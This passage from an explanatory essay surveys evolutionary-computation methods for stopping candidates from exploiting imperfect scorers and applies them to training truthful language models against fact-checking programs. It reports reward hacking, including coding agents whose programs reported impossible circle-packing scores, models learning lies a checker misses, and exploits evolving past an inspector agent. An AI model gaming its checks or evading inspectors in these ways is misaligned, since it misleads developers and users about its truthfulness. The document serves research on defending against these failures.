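Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, compared four ways of combining a surrogate score with the real measure on three mathematical test problems. Each run could use the real measure 1,200 times. The most stable method produced 24 offspring per generation, used the surrogate to pick the 12 most promising, and scored all 12 with the real measure. Only those 12 could become parents. The surrogate could still discard a good candidate, but overrating a bad one was not enough to make it a parent.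 This method beat ordinary evolution in almost all of 20 runs on one problem. On another, none of the four methods helped significantly with the basic surrogate.

Engineers also have to use the real measure often enough. *Approximate Fitness Functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2006), a patent, describes an earlier study that re-scored one candidate with the real measure every 50 generations, which gave misleading results when the fitness landscape was complex. The patent's method uses the real measure more often when the surrogate has recently made large errors.

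For a truth checker, the equivalent is to have experts check the answers it scores highest. In the worked example with three kinds of model, about 0.15% of models were liars by generation 10. If experts checked one answer from each of 100 random models, they would have about a 14% chance of finding a lie. But only an undetected lie could earn the top reward of 2, so an expert who checked just one of the highest-scoring answers would find a lie.

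By contrast, the experts at Cundy and Gleave's imaginary company saw only flagged answers, so they never saw the undetected lies. Also sending them some of the highest-scoring unflagged answers would be a simple change to test.

Part of this method has worked with language models. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier in each round on the provers' latest solutions, using known answers to maths problems. The stricter rule, which allows rewards only for answers checked by experts, seems untested on open factual questions. It would also be expensive, since half of the offspring in Gräning and colleagues' best method still needed the real measure.

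### Learning where a simulator is reliable

Simulators also give quick scores in place of real tests, but robots that evolve in them often fail outside. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot and scored each by how far the robot walked in ten seconds. The best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. Just two numbers determined each gait, so the team could map scores across the full range of gaits with 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulator's map had four main peaks, while the real robot's seemed to have only one. In one region, though, gaits did well in both, and the simulated and real movements looked alike.

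Their method, the transferability approach, teaches the search to stay in such regions:

1. The program tries a few gaits on the real robot and compares the robot's path with the simulated one.
2. From these comparisons, it learns to predict how closely the simulator will match reality for other gaits, using simple features such as the robot's average height.
3. It evolves gaits for two goals at once, distance in the simulator and a good predicted match with reality.
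4. Every 20 generations, it tries the gait least like the others on the real robot and updates its predictions.
5. At the end, it picks the gait that goes farthest in the simulator among those with a good enough predicted match.

This approach produced gaits that went about as far in reality as in simulation, using about ten real trials. They also went farther on the real robot than gaits from any of the four alternatives, which included evolving directly on the robot and using a surrogate that predicted real distance. Mouret and colleagues argue that learning to predict where a simulator fails is easier than learning to predict fitness. A model that predicts how far a gait will really go has to capture the robot's physics, but a simple speed limit might identify the gaits that the simulator gets wrong.

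The method found good gaits but missed the best ones, which covered about 1,500 mm. It also needs a simulator that is accurate for at least some good solutions. The test problem was easy, with only two numbers to evolve, but *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, later applied the approach to a humanoid robot.

A developer could similarly train a model to predict when a truth checker will agree with an expert. This may be easier than judging truth, because the model could learn, for example, that a fact-checking program is unreliable about the order of events without having to work out the order in any particular story. Amatya and colleagues' hand-labelled claims showed that VeriScore is much more reliable when it accepts a claim than when it rejects one, which already provides a very crude prediction of this kind. A developer could use it by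 rewarding accepted claims as usual and sending a sample of rejected ones to a person instead of penalising them all.

This would require experts to judge a small but varied set of answers, and to judge new ones as the model changed. Without the new verdicts, the model could learn to write lies that resemble the answers on which the checker is reliable. Nobody appears to have trained a language model against a truth checker in this way.

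### Making unreliable details useless

Engineers can also stop candidates from benefiting from a simulator's errors. For *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles and seek light. They added different amounts of random noise to the simulation, and behaviour transferred best to the real robot when the amount of noise was realistic.

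Two years later, Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* turned this into a general method. The designer decides which features of the world the robot needs to use, simulates those, and varies everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that depends on a randomly varied detail will do well in some trials and badly in others, so only controllers that ignore such details score well every time. In one of Jakobi's experiments, controllers evolved to tell a triangle from a square and steer a robot towards the triangle. Those that did reliably well in simulation were extremely robust in the real world, even under very noisy conditions.

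Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general rule for choosing what to vary or by how much, so the method can take a lot of trial and error. If the designer overlooks a detail, evolution can exploit it.

A developer could vary an answer's style before a truth checker scores it. Suppose the checker gives 8 points to a true answer and 5 to a false one, but adds 4 for a confident tone. A confident false answer then gets 9 points and beats a cautious true one, which gets 8. If a program first rewrites every answer in a confident or cautious tone, chosen at random, tone adds an average of 2 points to both kinds of answer, so true answers average 10 points and false ones 7.

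The rewriting needs no labelled answers, but the developer needs some to find out which details mislead the judge. A serious drawback is that a cautious tone can be an honest sign of doubt, and random rewriting would remove any reward for using it correctly. Rewriting also would not catch omissions, since a missing fact stays missing in every version.

Namjoo and colleagues tested classifiers by reversing the style of true and false answers, but did not use this to train a model. Developers have tried the related idea of using several checkers so that a model cannot rely on one checker's quirks. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in a 2023 study of groups of reward models that this reduced exploits but did not eliminate them, because the reward models shared some errors.

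### Keeping test results separate

Good results on some tests can give a candidate a high total score despite a serious failure on another. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 for evolving computer programs, uses the test results one at a time instead of adding them up. To choose each parent, it puts the tests in a new random order and keeps only the candidates that did best on the first test. Among those, it keeps the ones that did best on the next test, and it continues until one candidate is left or the tests run out. If several are left, it picks one at random.

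Suppose three models get these scores:

| Model | Fact-checking program | Lie detector | Questions with known answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 9 | 18 |

A program that selected by total score would choose A, which does well with the two imperfect checkers but badly on questions with known answers. Lexicase selection chooses A when either of those checkers comes first and C when the known answers come first, so it never chooses B, the most consistent model. C is a parent a third of the time, which keeps its strengths in the population.

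In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Spector compared selection methods on 29 introductory programming problems. They evolved solutions to more of the problems with lexicase selection than with a standard method that compares candidates by total error. Under lexicase selection, a program that handles one unusual case correctly can survive even if it fails most others, and its descendants can build on that ability.

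This also lets one faulty test do more damage. If C's score of 9 came from an exploit, C would still be chosen as a parent a third of the time, despite having the lowest total.

Pass-or-fail tests work differently because many candidates tie. A model that passes every test survives whatever the order of the tests, and a model that fails even one always loses to it, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for a failed honesty test. But false alarms then do more harm. If 20 independent tests each wrongly fail a truthful model 5% of the time, the model passes them all only 36% of the time.

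Lexicase selection only changes how test results are used, so each test still needs its own source of truth. GEPA, a 2025 method for evolving prompts, follows a related rule, drawing parents from the prompts that score best on at least one example. This shows that the idea can work with language models, but using it to select truthful models is still a proposal.

### Inspecting programs before they reproduce

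Some exploits are obvious to anyone who reads the winning program, so researchers have begun to automate the reading. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which coding agents evolve programs. After a program gets its score, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

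The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best packings total about 2.636. In runs without inspection, programs by the stronger of two models reported totals above ten billion. The researchers later removed every score above 3 from those runs, so the best remaining scores can be compared. Each row covers two runs with inspection and two without.

| Model writing the programs | Could look up earlier attempts | Share flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without |
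|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection helped the stronger model, but these scores show no gain. Deleting impossible totals at the end worked at least as well. This is rarely possible for factual answers, because a false answer doesn't come with an impossible score. They also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The difference between the two models is striking, but it comes from one task and a few runs, and the researchers give no error rate for the inspector.

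Barring a program has the same effect as giving it a score of zero, so an inspector is in effect a second fitness function. If it makes mistakes, selection can favor the programs that exploit them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are exploits and the inspector catches 90 of them. The ten it misses make up about 1% of the remaining 910 programs. But if exploits get the highest scores and the top ten programs become parents, every parent is one of those ten. If their offspring inherit the features that got them past the inspector, it will catch a much smaller share of the exploits in the next generation.

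A developer could slow this down by choosing parents at random from all the programs that pass. About one parent in 91 would then be an exploit, but selection would no longer favour better programs. The developer could also have people inspect the few programs with the most descendants and, when they find an exploit, delete its whole line of descent, much as Ofria did with his organisms.

Inspection is already in use for code, where the inspector can read and run the whole program. An inspector of factual answers would need evidence from outside the answer. Developers filter training answers with fact-checking programs, as Chen and colleagues did, but that is only the original check. A second, independent inspection of the answers that pass is still mostly a proposal.

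### Why held-out checkers wear out

A developer can also keep one checker out of training and use it only to evaluate the trained models, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. This checker remains independent only as long as its results don't influence which models the developer keeps.

Suppose 200 models guess at random on 1,000 true-or-false questions that nobody used in training. The developer takes the roughly 100 models that scored above 50% and combines them by majority vote. These models averaged about 51.3% by luck, and the vote combines their small advantages into a score of about 60%. On new questions, the combined model would still score 50%. The developer's choice of which models to keep leaked information about the answers into the combined model.

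Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, meaning that each choice depends on earlier results from the same data. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse held-out data more times before its scores become misleading. Their program compares a model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Otherwise it reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. In a simulation where no model could really beat 50%, an ordinary held-out set gave scores above 60%, while the program's scores stayed near 50%.

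Repeated use can make a test unreliable more slowly than the worst case suggests. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two long-used benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models that had done best on the old images generally still did best. The researchers concluded that repeated use of the old tests was probably not the main cause of the fall. But those models came from many teams that wanted better image recognition, and an automated search that tries thousands of variants could make a test unreliable much faster.

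The safest policy is to use the held-out test once. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to improve the program through which another model works as an agent. The models could test their changes on 160 tasks. The researchers then froze the final program and ran it on 448 different tasks. The best program scored 46.3 points, compared with 29.7 for the original, so the improvement carried over to new tasks. But all five benchmarks behind the tasks rely at least partly on a language model as a judge. A program that got higher scores from these judges without doing better work would have kept that advantage on the new tasks.

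A held-out truth checker has the same weakness, because its errors are systematic and new questions don't remove them. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a truthful model, 85% produce a liar that the checker catches, and 5% produce a liar that it misses. A developer who trains once and releases the model only if it passes has a 5% chance of releasing a liar. A developer who uses the same checker but retrains until a model passes has a 33% chance, because a third of the models that pass are liars. Developers should therefore record how many models a held-out checker has rejected, and treat a pass after many failures as weaker evidence.

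Engineers can also replace tests that no longer expose flaws. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a ranking function. This is a measure that should fall, with limited delays, as a geometric procedure simplifies a shape. In early runs, the evolved functions exploited clues in their input about how many steps the procedure had already taken. Bérczi removed those clues and added harder shapes whenever a function passed too easily. One function eventually had no failures on 71 shapes. Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it, expanded the test to 100 shapes and evolved a new function that passed them all.

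Bérczi could construct hard cases because a computer can work out how each shape changes, but for factual questions somebody has to establish every new answer. LiveBench, a benchmark launched in 2024, is a working example of this remedy. It uses questions with objective answers and regularly replaces them. The remedy is harder to apply where the truth takes longer to establish than the model takes to adapt.
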